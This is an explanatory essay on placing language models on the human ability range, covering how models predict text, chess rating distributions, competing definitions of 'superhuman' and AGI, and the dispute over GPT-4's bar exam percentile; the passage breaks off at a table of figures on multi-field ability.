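# Language models at the top of the human range: does matching the best experts count as superhuman?

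## What does it mean to place a language model on the human range of ability?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, which lets it write text one piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers train these programs on enormous collections of writing by people ranging from schoolchildren to Nobel laureates. Language models now take exams and enter competitions meant for people, so they are often described by their place on the human scale, as average, expert, or better than any expert. The usual word for the last of these is "superhuman", though writers use it to mean quite different things.

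### How a language model writes

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works through a toy case with a vocabulary of three tokens. Given the text "The dog chased", the model assigns a score of 2.0 to "cat", 1.0 to "ball" and 0.1 to "car" as the next token. A standard formula, the softmax, raises the number *e* to each score and divides by the total, giving probabilities of 66, 24 and 10 per cent. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. A real model does the same with a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and typically takes account of about 100,000 tokens of preceding text.

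The scores come from training. Developers run the model over real documents, between 1 and 20 trillion tokens of them by Krishnamurthy's figures, and at each position compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The model above would get a penalty of about 0.4 if the next token was "cat" and about 2.3 if it was "car". An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that each prediction during training starts from the correct preceding tokens, not from the model's own guesses.

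This kind of training produces a probability distribution, which is a list of all possible continuations with a probability for each. Suppose that seven writers in ten complete a sentence about the capital of Australia with "Canberra" and three with "Sydney". The model with the lowest average penalty gives Canberra 70 per cent and Sydney 30, because the penalty takes no account of which city is correct. A perfect predictor of human text therefore reproduces people's mistakes at the rate people make them.

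Whoever runs the model can still change how it samples by setting the temperature, a number by which the program divides every score before applying the softmax. At a temperature of one, it samples from the probabilities as the model learned them. In the example above, "cat" has a probability of 66 per cent at a temperature of one, 86 per cent at 0.5 and 50 per cent at 2. Near zero, the program writes "cat" every time. In the Australian example, a temperature near zero yields the right capital every time, even though three in ten writers got it wrong. If most writers had been wrong, it would yield the wrong capital every time. At a temperature of one, according to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), the program occasionally draws a very improbable token, and the text can degenerate. Some sampling methods therefore exclude the least likely tokens before drawing.

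A user has more control through the prompt, the text the model receives at the start. Krishnamurthy points out that once generation starts, the prompt is simply the first part of the document. But every later probability depends on it. Giving a model a context that changes its predictions is called conditioning, and it lets users draw on the range of human ability in the training text. A document that begins like a hydrology paper usually continues like one. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, observes that people tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to each question will discuss water like a hydrologist and bugs like an entomologist. But conditioning on a subject selects the people who write about it, whether or not they are accurate, so the model will also discuss astrology like an astrologer. Cunningham names conspiracy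 theories and partisan politics as areas where the most talkative people may be the least accurate. The same model can therefore write as a weak author or a strong one, and a sample of its text shows the ability of the character it is writing more directly than the model's own.

Training a language model on a simple task can produce a complex mechanism. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that some readers confuse the task that shaped a model with how the model works when they conclude that it must look up which words tend to follow which. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about neither. The essay cites Anthropic's research into how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the network represents its position in the line on a helix-like curve in six dimensions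 and compares quantities by rotating such curves, which is very different from consulting a table of word frequencies. This finding shows that a simple training task can need complex machinery, but it doesn't show how capable a model is.

### From base model to assistant

The model described so far is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A base model continues documents. Given an examination question, it may produce an answer or another question, since either can come next in a real document.

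Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Part of it is further imitation, in which people write examples of good responses and the model learns to predict them. Cunningham still calls this imitative learning, but the model now imitates a much narrower set of people, the paid and often non-expert raters who write the examples. He suspects that this makes the model lose some of the niche knowledge that only experts have. The other part is reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human ratings or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

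Training on human text explains less about a model's abilities once reinforcement learning is added. Cunningham notes that when a model is trained on human ratings, its goal reflects how people judge responses rather than how they write them, and many people can recognise a better answer than they could produce. When responses are checked automatically, no person needs to be able to judge them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Arguments about the limits of imitation therefore apply most directly to base models, while nearly all the impressive test results come from systems that have had substantial further training.

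### The top of a range of people

Chess gives the clearest picture of how an ability varies across a population, because players have numerical ratings. A player's Elo rating rises when they do better than expected against rated opponents and falls when they do worse. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* (Vaci and Bilalić, 2016) describes the records of the German chess federation, which cover some 131,000 people, including hobby players. Their ratings form a bell curve with a mean of 1592 and a standard deviation of 369, so about two thirds of the players are rated between 1220 and 1960. Beginners are far below the mean, at around 800, and the few grandmasters are above 2500.

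That right-hand edge is the upper tail, the small share of people with the highest ability. A person's percentile is the share of the group they rank above. If the German ratings followed the bell curve exactly, the top one per cent would begin near 2450, and a player with that rating would be at the 99th percentile, with about 1,300 people rated as high or higher.

A percentile is meaningful only relative to a reference group. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compares the German chess rating list with that of the International Chess Federation, which at first admitted only players of master strength and later lowered the threshold in stages. In 2008 each list had around 120,000 names, but their ratings overlapped only at the top of the German range and the bottom of the international one. The same rating could therefore put a player near the top of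 the first list and near the bottom of the second. *Structure constrained by metadata in networks of chess players* allows a similar comparison between over-the-board games, where the mean rating was 1884, and games on internet sites, where it was 1692 with a standard deviation of 228. A rating of 1884 is average in the first group and higher than roughly 80 per cent of ratings in the second. The two groups earn their ratings in separate pools, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic better than they describe any particular player. None of these lists or groups includes the great majority of people, who do not play rated games and would lose easily to an ordinary club player.

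Claims about AI raise the same difficulty. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions an AI agent (a system that acts with little supervision) that placed in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. The reference group is the teams that entered. They are surely far better at the task than the public, but the percentile doesn't show how they compare with the best professionals in the world. Most abilities are also harder to place than chess; nobody keeps a rating list for learned conversation, for example.

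### The puzzle, and two questions

The human range has an upper end. According to *Superhuman isn't well specified*, the best human chess player has reached a rating of 2837, while the best chess programs stand at about 3700. Those programs got there by calculation and by playing against themselves. A language model starts from human writing, which includes nothing by an author far better than the best human one. If training rewards a model for matching what people write, it is hard to see where anything better would come from. One might even expect the model to fall short of the best humans, since experts wrote only a fraction of the text.

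Models write at expert level on demand in almost any field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, records scores above 90 per cent on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law and above 80 per cent on graduate-level science questions. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Olympiad competitors are very gifted schoolchildren, so we need to state which humans the models are being compared with. The breadth is more striking, because a person who performed this well in law, chemistry and mathematics would be very hard to find. The report also calls the systems "jagged", because they can do well on difficult tests but fail some basic tasks, and warns that test scores often overstate practical usefulness.

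Cunningham asked in 2023 whether an AI that imitates people would ever beat them, and found surprisingly little discussion and not much evidence either way. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a later article on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training an AI to predict humans is enough "in principle" for it to surpass them, just as students can exceed their teachers. Its writers drafted it in early 2025, when they thought models had not quite reached that point, and later added a note that AIs had begun to do novel mathematical work and to outperform human mathematicians in some respects. Their argument answers the objection that such training could never surpass humans, but it doesn't show what any particular training method will achieve.

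Placing a language model on the human range raises two questions, which call for different kinds of evidence. The first is whether the model has the upper tail, meaning that a suitable prompt or further training can draw from it work at or above the level of the few most able people. Theory and experiment can answer that. The second is whether having the upper tail counts as superhuman, which experiments alone cannot settle because the answer also depends on what the word ought to mean. Chess programs are uncontroversially superhuman, but *Superhuman isn't well specified* contrasts them with CheXNet, a 2017 system for detecting pneumonia in X-ray images that did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. PauseAI, a campaign group, uses "superhuman" in *State-of-the-art AI capabilities vs humans* to mean better than all humans, so a single better radiologist would disqualify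 CheXNet. Cunningham offers four formal standards, the weakest of which requires only that a system's error be no larger than people's average error.

The choice of meaning has practical consequences. Forecasters want to know whether human performance is a limit for these systems or a level they will pass, and nobody can check a prediction of "superhuman" AI by some date until somebody says which people the AI must beat. Developers face similar comparisons when they decide on safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. In the same year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The danger that worried them, expert-level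 help for people who are not experts, arises well before any system outdoes the best scientist. Public claims are even less precise. PauseAI's list, last updated in September 2024, puts the speed at which a model reads a book under the same heading as beating the world's best chess players.

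## What must a system do to count as superhuman?

Writers have called systems "superhuman" for outdoing people in accuracy, speed, price or the range of jobs they can do. Cunningham gives the most exact definitions, in four standards that deal only with accuracy. Each standard compares a computer's average error with the error of a group of people, but they differ in how they reduce the group's errors to a single number.

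### Four standards of accuracy

The standards apply to questions with a correct numerical answer. In the formulas, *a* is the correct answer, *c* is the computer's answer and *hᵢ* is the answer of person *i* in a group of *m* people. E means the average over all the questions, Σ the sum over the people, and min the smallest value. The error on a question is the squared difference between the given answer and the correct one. Squaring makes every error positive and gives large errors more weight, so an answer that is out by 4 has sixteen times the error of one that is out by 1.

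| Standard | The computer's error must be no larger than | Formula | Error to beat in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | people's average error | E[(a − c)²] ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 6.78 |
| Medium | the error of people's averaged answer | E[(a − c)²] ≤ E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] | 1.96 |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | E[(a − c)²] ≤ minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 3 |
| Super-strong | the error of the best person on each question | E[(a − c)²] ≤ E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] | 1 |

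The last column comes from an invented example. Three experts each answer three questions, and the true answer to every question is 0. Expert A answers 1, 2 and −2. Expert B answers −3, 1 and 3, and expert C answers 4, 4 and −1. A's squared errors are 1, 4 and 4, which average 3. B's squared errors average 6.33, and C's average 11. The weak standard uses the mean of these three averages, 6.78, and the strong standard uses the smallest, A's 3.

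The medium standard averages the answers before measuring the error. The averaged answers to the three questions are 0.67, 2.33 and 0, and their mean squared error is 1.96. The super-strong standard uses the closest answer to each question. A is closest on the first, B on the second and C on the third, and each is off by 1, so the mean squared error to beat is 1.

A model with a mean squared error of 2.5 would pass the weak and strong standards but fail the medium and super-strong ones. It would be more accurate than any of the three experts but less accurate than the average of their answers. Averaging helps here because the experts err in different directions. On the third question, for example, A's and C's errors of −2 and −1 cancel B's error of 3.

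If the experts all err in the same direction, the advantage disappears. Without the minus signs, every answer is too high. Each expert's own error and the thresholds of 6.78, 3 and 1 stay the same, but the averaged answers become 2.67, 2.33 and 2. Their error rises to 5.52, which the model beats easily. This is why Cunningham notes that the medium and strong standards have no fixed order. Either "better than the best expert" or "better than a panel of experts" can be the harder claim to establish.

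Cunningham finds the super-strong standard the most interesting, because he thinks a model that imitates people can easily meet the other three by smoothing out their random errors and combining their expertise. The super-strong standard takes the best answer anyone in the group gives to each question, so no actual person may perform at that level. It also gets harder to meet as the group grows, partly because it rewards lucky guesses. If a million people guess at random, somebody will be almost exactly right on each question, and the standard credits the group with that guess. Luck matters less under the strong standard, where one person has to stay lucky over the whole set of questions.

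### Whom to beat, and by how much

Most definitions in use name a group of people for comparison, and sometimes a margin, rather than an error formula. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that is about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. An "emerging" system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th and an "exceptional" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms all humans. The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing would be compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

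Their examples show how far apart the top two levels are. They rate Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's first champion Go program, as only exceptional. Their superhuman examples are later game programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. Deep Blue's lower place is reasonable, because one estimate puts its rating at about 2850, roughly level with the best human players. Today's champions might well beat it.

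Even a careful scale can switch reference groups. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. That compares it with the general public, but by their own rule they should have compared it with people who can draw.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a lower bar, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and people with strong forecasting records, uses a much more demanding definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the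 economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

In any single occupation, up to a tenth of professionals could still be better than such a system. But nobody is at the 90th percentile as a lawyer, an accountant and a software engineer, let alone in every other office job. A system that only just met the definition would fall short of the best people in each field but have a wider range than any person. A footnote on the same page describes the threshold differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who read only the footnote would think the panel was forecasting a much stronger system.

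Older definitions require a large margin. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He set the bar that high because designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In his 1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creative work in science. His later book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in almost every field that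 matters. That version doesn't mention the best brains, and neither writer quantifies "far", "much" or "greatly".

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a numerical threshold based on the spread of ability among people. The group, which forecasts AI progress, defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as an AI whose lead over the best human researcher at a leading AI project is twice that researcher's lead over the project's median researcher, measured in standard deviations of a bell curve. If the best of about 740 researchers at a project is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 6 above that researcher, or 9 above the median. On a bell curve, only about one person in nine billion billion would be that good, so the forecasters define the scale by imagining an unlimited supply of researchers, for example from parallel Earths. They define artificial superintelligence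 in the same way, but compare the AI with the best person and the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The choice of unit makes a great difference. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gave an earlier version of these definitions, which measured the gap in doublings of skill, roughly the value of a researcher's labour. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the gap is two doublings, and the AI's work would have to be worth sixteen times the best researcher's. An employer might be able to recognise a sixteenfold advantage. The newer version uses standard deviations, and nobody has observed ability at nine of them, so it defines the term without providing a test for it.

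A third kind of margin is statistical. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets its superintelligence level above groups of experts, which is closer to Cunningham's medium standard than to his strong one. For each family of tasks, it subtracts the experts' average score from the system's and divides the difference by the standard error, a measure of how much chance could have affected the comparison. The result must reach a set threshold, for example 2. The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so a smaller lead is enough when there are more tasks. If the difference in scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points, a system needs a lead of 2 points over 100 tasks but only 0.2 points over 10,000. A system can therefore pass with a lead that is real but small, while Good and Bostrom wanted a large one. The scale also sets other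 conditions for its top level, including sustained self-improvement.

Breadth is a separate matter from margin. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls current models "already superhuman in many respects" but reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks, which rules out AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Without some condition on breadth, superhuman machines would date back centuries. Cunningham dates the point when machines surpassed humans at arithmetic to 1642, the year of Pascal's mechanical calculator. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by putting calculator software at level 0, "No AI", however well it calculates.

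### Speed, cost and number of copies

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence by the source of their advantage. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Only a quality superintelligence has to produce even one piece of thinking that a person could not produce given enough time.

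Large organisations already give some idea of the collective form. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses the example of the shop chain Target stopping someone from stealing chewing gum. The company can react as quickly as an individual, but only because it worked out the procedures and incentives beforehand, perhaps over months or years. It was probably much smarter than one person at that planning, but it does no extra problem-solving during the theft. A group's advantage over an individual therefore depends on how much time the task allows.

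Kokotajlo and Lifland give the clearest example of calling a system superhuman because of its speed and numbers. Their "superhuman coder" matches the best human coder at the programming that AI research requires, but works faster and runs cheaply enough for a company to use many copies. The full definition requires that 5 per cent of an AI company's computing budget be enough to run thirty times as many agents as the company has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's top coder. Together, the agents would have the coding output of 900 top coders for every human researcher, although the best human coder could have written any given piece of the code.

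Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate what this extra labour would achieve. They suppose that coding would become about a hundred times faster, but that progress in AI software would speed up only fivefold, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Fivefold is still a large effect for a system whose work is no better than the best human coder's. A "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher and has the same advantages in speed and numbers, would speed up progress 25-fold. The forecasters acknowledge that these figures rest heavily on judgement.

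By December 2025, AI Futures Project forecasters had dropped the requirement of thirty times the speed and thirty times the numbers. They still use the term "superhuman AI researcher," but now require only that the system match the productivity of a project's best researchers. It must still be able to replace the entire research staff on a small share of the project's computing budget, which amounts to a laboratory where everyone is as good as the best person. No such laboratory exists, so the term is still partly justified, but by the capability of the whole workforce rather than that of each worker.

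Cost can also count against a system, though not against a chess program, which costs almost nothing to run. In late 2024, OpenAI first reported that its o3 model had scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles on which workers hired online averaged about 64 per cent. The model attempted each puzzle 1,024 times and generated around 57 million tokens per puzzle. This cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person can solve one for about $5.

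Strength and effort are separate scales. o3 was stronger than the average hired worker but worse on effort by a factor of about 600. The word "superhuman" doesn't distinguish between a system that spends $10,000 to beat every living person at a task and one that beats the average person for a few pence. Effort is also the less stable scale. Little more than a year after o3's result, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52 cents a puzzle, so any objection to calling o3 superhuman because of its price was short-lived.

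Some definitions limit cost. The Forecasting Research Institute sets the limit at five times the cost of human labour, which would have excluded o3's performance on the puzzles. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* compares the system and the experts under the same constraints, including a price cap. I. J. Good thought cost would matter little once engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, because he considered it fairly probable that twice the money would then buy an ultraintelligent one.

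### When a winning score is not enough

A system can beat the best people in ordinary play and still lose to a trick. The strongest Go programs are far better than any professional, yet certain odd strategies that would not work on a human player reliably defeat them. Researchers who design tests for language models, quoted by Cunningham, similarly warn that systems with "super-human" benchmark scores "nonetheless fail on simple challenge examples and falter in real-world scenarios".

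Whether such a weakness disqualifies a system depends on the definition. A rare failure barely changes an average over many games or questions. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses a stricter definition, under which a superhuman AGI must outperform a representative rational player in at least one game and never be outperformed by that player in any. Human experts must also judge its strategy to be no worse than average in every game. A Go program with a known weakness would struggle to meet this definition. For most purposes, the right definition depends on whether anyone will be looking for the weakness. An opponent in a competition would provoke a rare failure on purpose, but a reader who wants a good translation can live with one.

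Good worried that a machine might beat a chess grandmaster "merely by means of a stored opening trap", which "would be a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which by his count gave 1,440 starting positions and made memorised openings useless. A machine that still won would have shown that it was good at chess in general. Without further training, though, a chess program would do badly at many variants of the game that a grandmaster could pick up in an afternoon. The program is still superhuman at chess, but the claim doesn't extend beyond chess.

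Restrictions on the contest matter too. In 2019 an OpenAI system beat a top professional team at the video game Dota 2 and won more than 99 per cent of its games against the public, but only in a version with a small selection of the game's characters. Cunningham's list of games in which computers have passed people includes StarCraft, also dated 2019. DeepMind's AlphaStar had reached grandmaster level at StarCraft, but DeepMind's own announcement included a comment that it "doesn't feel superhuman". Both systems were extraordinarily good, but a short summary can easily make a system that is among the best players sound better than all of them.

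Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in the comparison should be able to use tools, including AI tools. They suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. They also distinguish what a system can do from what its users get out of it. They estimate that DALL-E 2 was at the expert level in theory but perhaps only at the competent level in practice, because most users found it too hard to write prompts that brought out its best work. They would classify a system by its potential, which favours language models because their output depends heavily on the prompt.

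In some tasks, no system can do better than the best people. An attentive adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, after which no opponent can beat them. A program that plays perfectly is only as good as that adult, so it would be odd to call it superhuman. Yet Cunningham's formulas would count it as superhuman on all four standards against a group of perfect players, because they require only that the program's error be no larger than the human error, and both are zero. His verbal definition of "superhuman" is stricter, requiring a system to answer some question better than any human can. Replacing "no larger than" with "smaller than" would make the formulas match that definition and exclude the noughts-and-crosses program. It would also exclude any system that exactly matches the best expert, even at a task with plenty of room for improvement.

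In other tasks, human judgement limits how well a computer can do. Cunningham argues that a sentence means what people take it to mean, so a computer cannot understand ordinary sentences better than everybody does. The same applies to content moderation when the correct decision is defined as the majority vote of human raters or the considered view of a senior employee. A computer can still beat individuals at such tasks by being more consistent, or beat amateurs when experts have supplied the answers. That meets a weaker standard of superhuman performance, but a score above the "human baseline" doesn't mean that the computer has detected something in the text that no person could.

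### The case for a strict use and for a loose one

When someone calls a chess program superhuman, a listener can conclude that no person will beat it and that asking a grandmaster to check its moves would be pointless. Neither conclusion holds for a system that matches the best expert, since that expert can still catch some of its mistakes. This is the best reason to reserve the word for systems that outperform everyone. English already has "expert-level" for the rest, and even the AI Futures Project has a separate name, "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", for a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Using the word strictly also keeps people from applying it to calculators and fast readers.

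The strict definition is hard to apply because nobody can test a system against every human. CheXNet, the X-ray system that did better than three of four radiologists, was also better than about 99 per cent of all people, because fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist. If it had beaten every radiologist in the world except one, it would not count as superhuman under the strict definition until that radiologist retired, even though the system itself had not changed. In fields without championships or ratings, the best person may never have taken the test, so strict claims are secure in chess but hard to establish almost everywhere else.

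Supporters of a looser use can also argue that a system that only matches human experts is still superhuman if it does so in every field, because no human can. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) applies "super-human" to a system that can perform roughly all human intellectual tasks "at or beyond expert level" without supervision. The essay illustrates this with an imagined person who has the combined abilities of the most capable people, speaks 100 languages, works fast, never tires and costs less than the minimum wage. It reserves "superintelligence" for feats that no human or group of humans could perform.

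The looser use of "superhuman" also better fits the point at which AI would start to have large effects. If Kokotajlo and Lifland are even roughly right, thousands of fast AI copies, each as good as the best human coder, would change AI research even if none of them wrote better code than that person. A policymaker who waited for a system to outperform 100 per cent of humans would then have waited too long. But that is a reason to watch speed, cost and the number of copies, and the word "superhuman" doesn't specify which of these to watch. A claim such as "as good as the best coder, at thirty times the speed" does, and it leaves much less room for dispute.

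Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that could beat people at every possible task without help, and 2116 for machines that could take over every human occupation completely. The dates are 69 years apart, even though machines that were better at every possible task could presumably do every job.

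## How high a bar is the top one per cent?

The top one per cent at any ability includes 80 million of the 8 billion people alive, and their skill varies enormously. Morris and colleagues' "exceptional" level begins at the 99th percentile and ends only where a system outperforms everyone, so two systems with that label may have very different abilities. Reaching the 99th percentile in many fields is also a very different achievement from reaching it in one.

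### Inside the top one per cent

If an ability follows a bell curve across everyone alive, the top one per cent begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. One person in a thousand is more than 3.09 above the mean, one in a million is more than 4.75 above it, and the best of 8 billion would be about 6.3 above it. The best person would therefore be about 4 standard deviations above the threshold for the top one per cent, which is farther than the threshold is from the mean. Half of the people in the top one per cent are within about a quarter of a standard deviation of the threshold.

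Percentiles hide differences in ability at the top because they measure the share of people someone outperforms, and very few people are in the far tail. An improvement of one standard deviation moves an average person from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but it moves someone already three standard deviations above average only from the 99.87th to the 99.997th.

Nobody has tested 8 billion people at anything, so the bell curve is only an assumption this far from the average. Chess offers a partial check. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analyses the August 2025 rating list of FIDE, the International Chess Federation, which has 201,015 players with a median rating of 1715, a mean of 1745 and a standard deviation of 225. If those ratings followed a bell curve, about 35 players would be above 2550. In fact roughly a quarter of the 1,306 grandmasters are, or about 325 people. *FIDE ratings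 of chess players*, which charts the list for December 2020, also finds "no sign of a normal distribution". If other abilities are like chess, the bell curve understates how far the best people are from the merely excellent.

Rating gaps also predict results. Under the Elo formula, a player with a rating lead of *d* should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player with a rating lead of 400 should therefore score about 91 points in 100 games. Thimons's figures imply that the top one per cent of the FIDE list, about 2,010 players, begins above 2342, and 2400 is a reasonable round figure for the threshold. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first at 2804 in December 2026, with the next two players 12 points behind.

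*CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the chess program Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. Chess programs, which players call engines, earn these ratings by playing each other, so the ratings depend on the pool of opponents and are only roughly comparable with human ratings. The table uses the lower figure.

| Player | Rating | Expected points in 100 games against the player in the next row |
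|---|---|---|
| Median player on the FIDE list | 1715 | 2 |
| Player at the 99th percentile of the list | about 2400 | 9 |
| Carlsen, December 2026 | 2804 | 0.3 |
| Stockfish 18 | 3829 | – |

A chess player who has just entered the top one per cent beats the median player almost every time and loses to Carlsen nearly as reliably. Stockfish leads Carlsen by about 1,000 rating points, almost as much as Carlsen leads the median player, so it makes no difference which human the program has to beat.

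Whether a system closer to the human record counts as superhuman can depend on the date of the comparison. Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882, in May 2014, is the highest anyone has reached, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the progress of AI. His rating in December 2026 was his lowest since November 2010. A program rated 2850, roughly the estimate for Deep Blue, would have been weaker than the best human in 2014 but stronger than every human in December 2026. AI Impacts adds that the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them.

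A program can also be better than the world chess champion without being better than every other human. Gukesh Dommaraju began his title defence in November 2026 rated 2710, 26th in the world, according to Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион*. A program rated 2711 would have been better than him but worse than 25 other people. After six games, he was losing the match 4–2 to Javokhir Sindarov, according to ETV Bharat's *Game 6 Gukesh vs Sindarov* (2026).

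### The same score against different people

As FIDE lowered the threshold for its rating list, the percentile of a given rating rose. The first list, published in 1971, had 592 players, all rated above 2200, according to *FIDE Ratings Revisited*.

Even today the same rating can stand for different levels of skill. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* uses a rival rating system as a check and estimates that official ratings are on average 162 points too high for Danish players and 227 points too low for Sri Lankan players. If both averages are right, a typical Sri Lankan rated 1800 should score about nine points in ten games against a typical Dane with the same rating.

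The best-known dispute of this kind over a language model concerns GPT-4. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. The examiners publish no percentiles for this exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the 90th percentile matched a chart from a February sitting of a similar exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than first-time takers, so Martínez compared the same score with a different group of test takers.

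| GPT-4's estimated percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 drops from the 62nd percentile to the 45th when it is compared only with first-time candidates who passed. Of every 100 first-time candidates, 62 scored below GPT-4, but 31 of those 62 failed the exam. GPT-4 therefore beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45 per cent. (Martínez's abstract gives 48 per cent, but his tables support 45.) Those who pass are the ones who become lawyers, so the model reported to be in the top tenth scored slightly below the middle of the profession's new entrants.

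These percentiles are estimates, because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and inferred its width from the pass rate in New York. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam rejected his conclusion. But his objection to the February chart doesn't depend on the bell curve, since the result falls to the 68th percentile on the July chart for the same Illinois exam.

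Martínez also checked the score itself. In his trials, GPT-4 got 75.6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 75.7 per cent in the original test. He trusted the essay score less, because the lawyers who marked the essays had no official marking guide or training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays came from the model.

The prompt mattered about as much as the comparison group. GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5 per cent when given a detailed prompt with worked examples. Among candidates who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Changing the temperature made no significant difference. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a percentile for a newer model is just as hard to interpret without knowing the comparison group and the prompt.

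### Expert in every field at once

The top one per cent at any one ability includes 80 million people, so being in it is hardly superhuman. Being in the top one per cent in many fields at once is much rarer. If abilities in different fields were unrelated, a person's chance of being in the top one per cent in *k* fields would be 1 in 100^k. For five fields that is 1 in 10 billion, so we would expect about one such person on Earth.

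In reality, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. A simple model treats ability in each field as an equal mixture of two parts, a general factor *G* that a person brings to every field and a specific part *Sᵢ* for field *i*:

ability in field *i* = √0.5 × *G* + √0.5 × *Sᵢ*

Both parts follow bell curves, and abilities in any two fields have a correlation of 0.5. For a person with a known *G*, abilities in different fields are independent, so the chance of being in the top one per cent in all *k* fields is the chance for one field raised to the power *k*. Averaging over all values of *G* gives the figures below.

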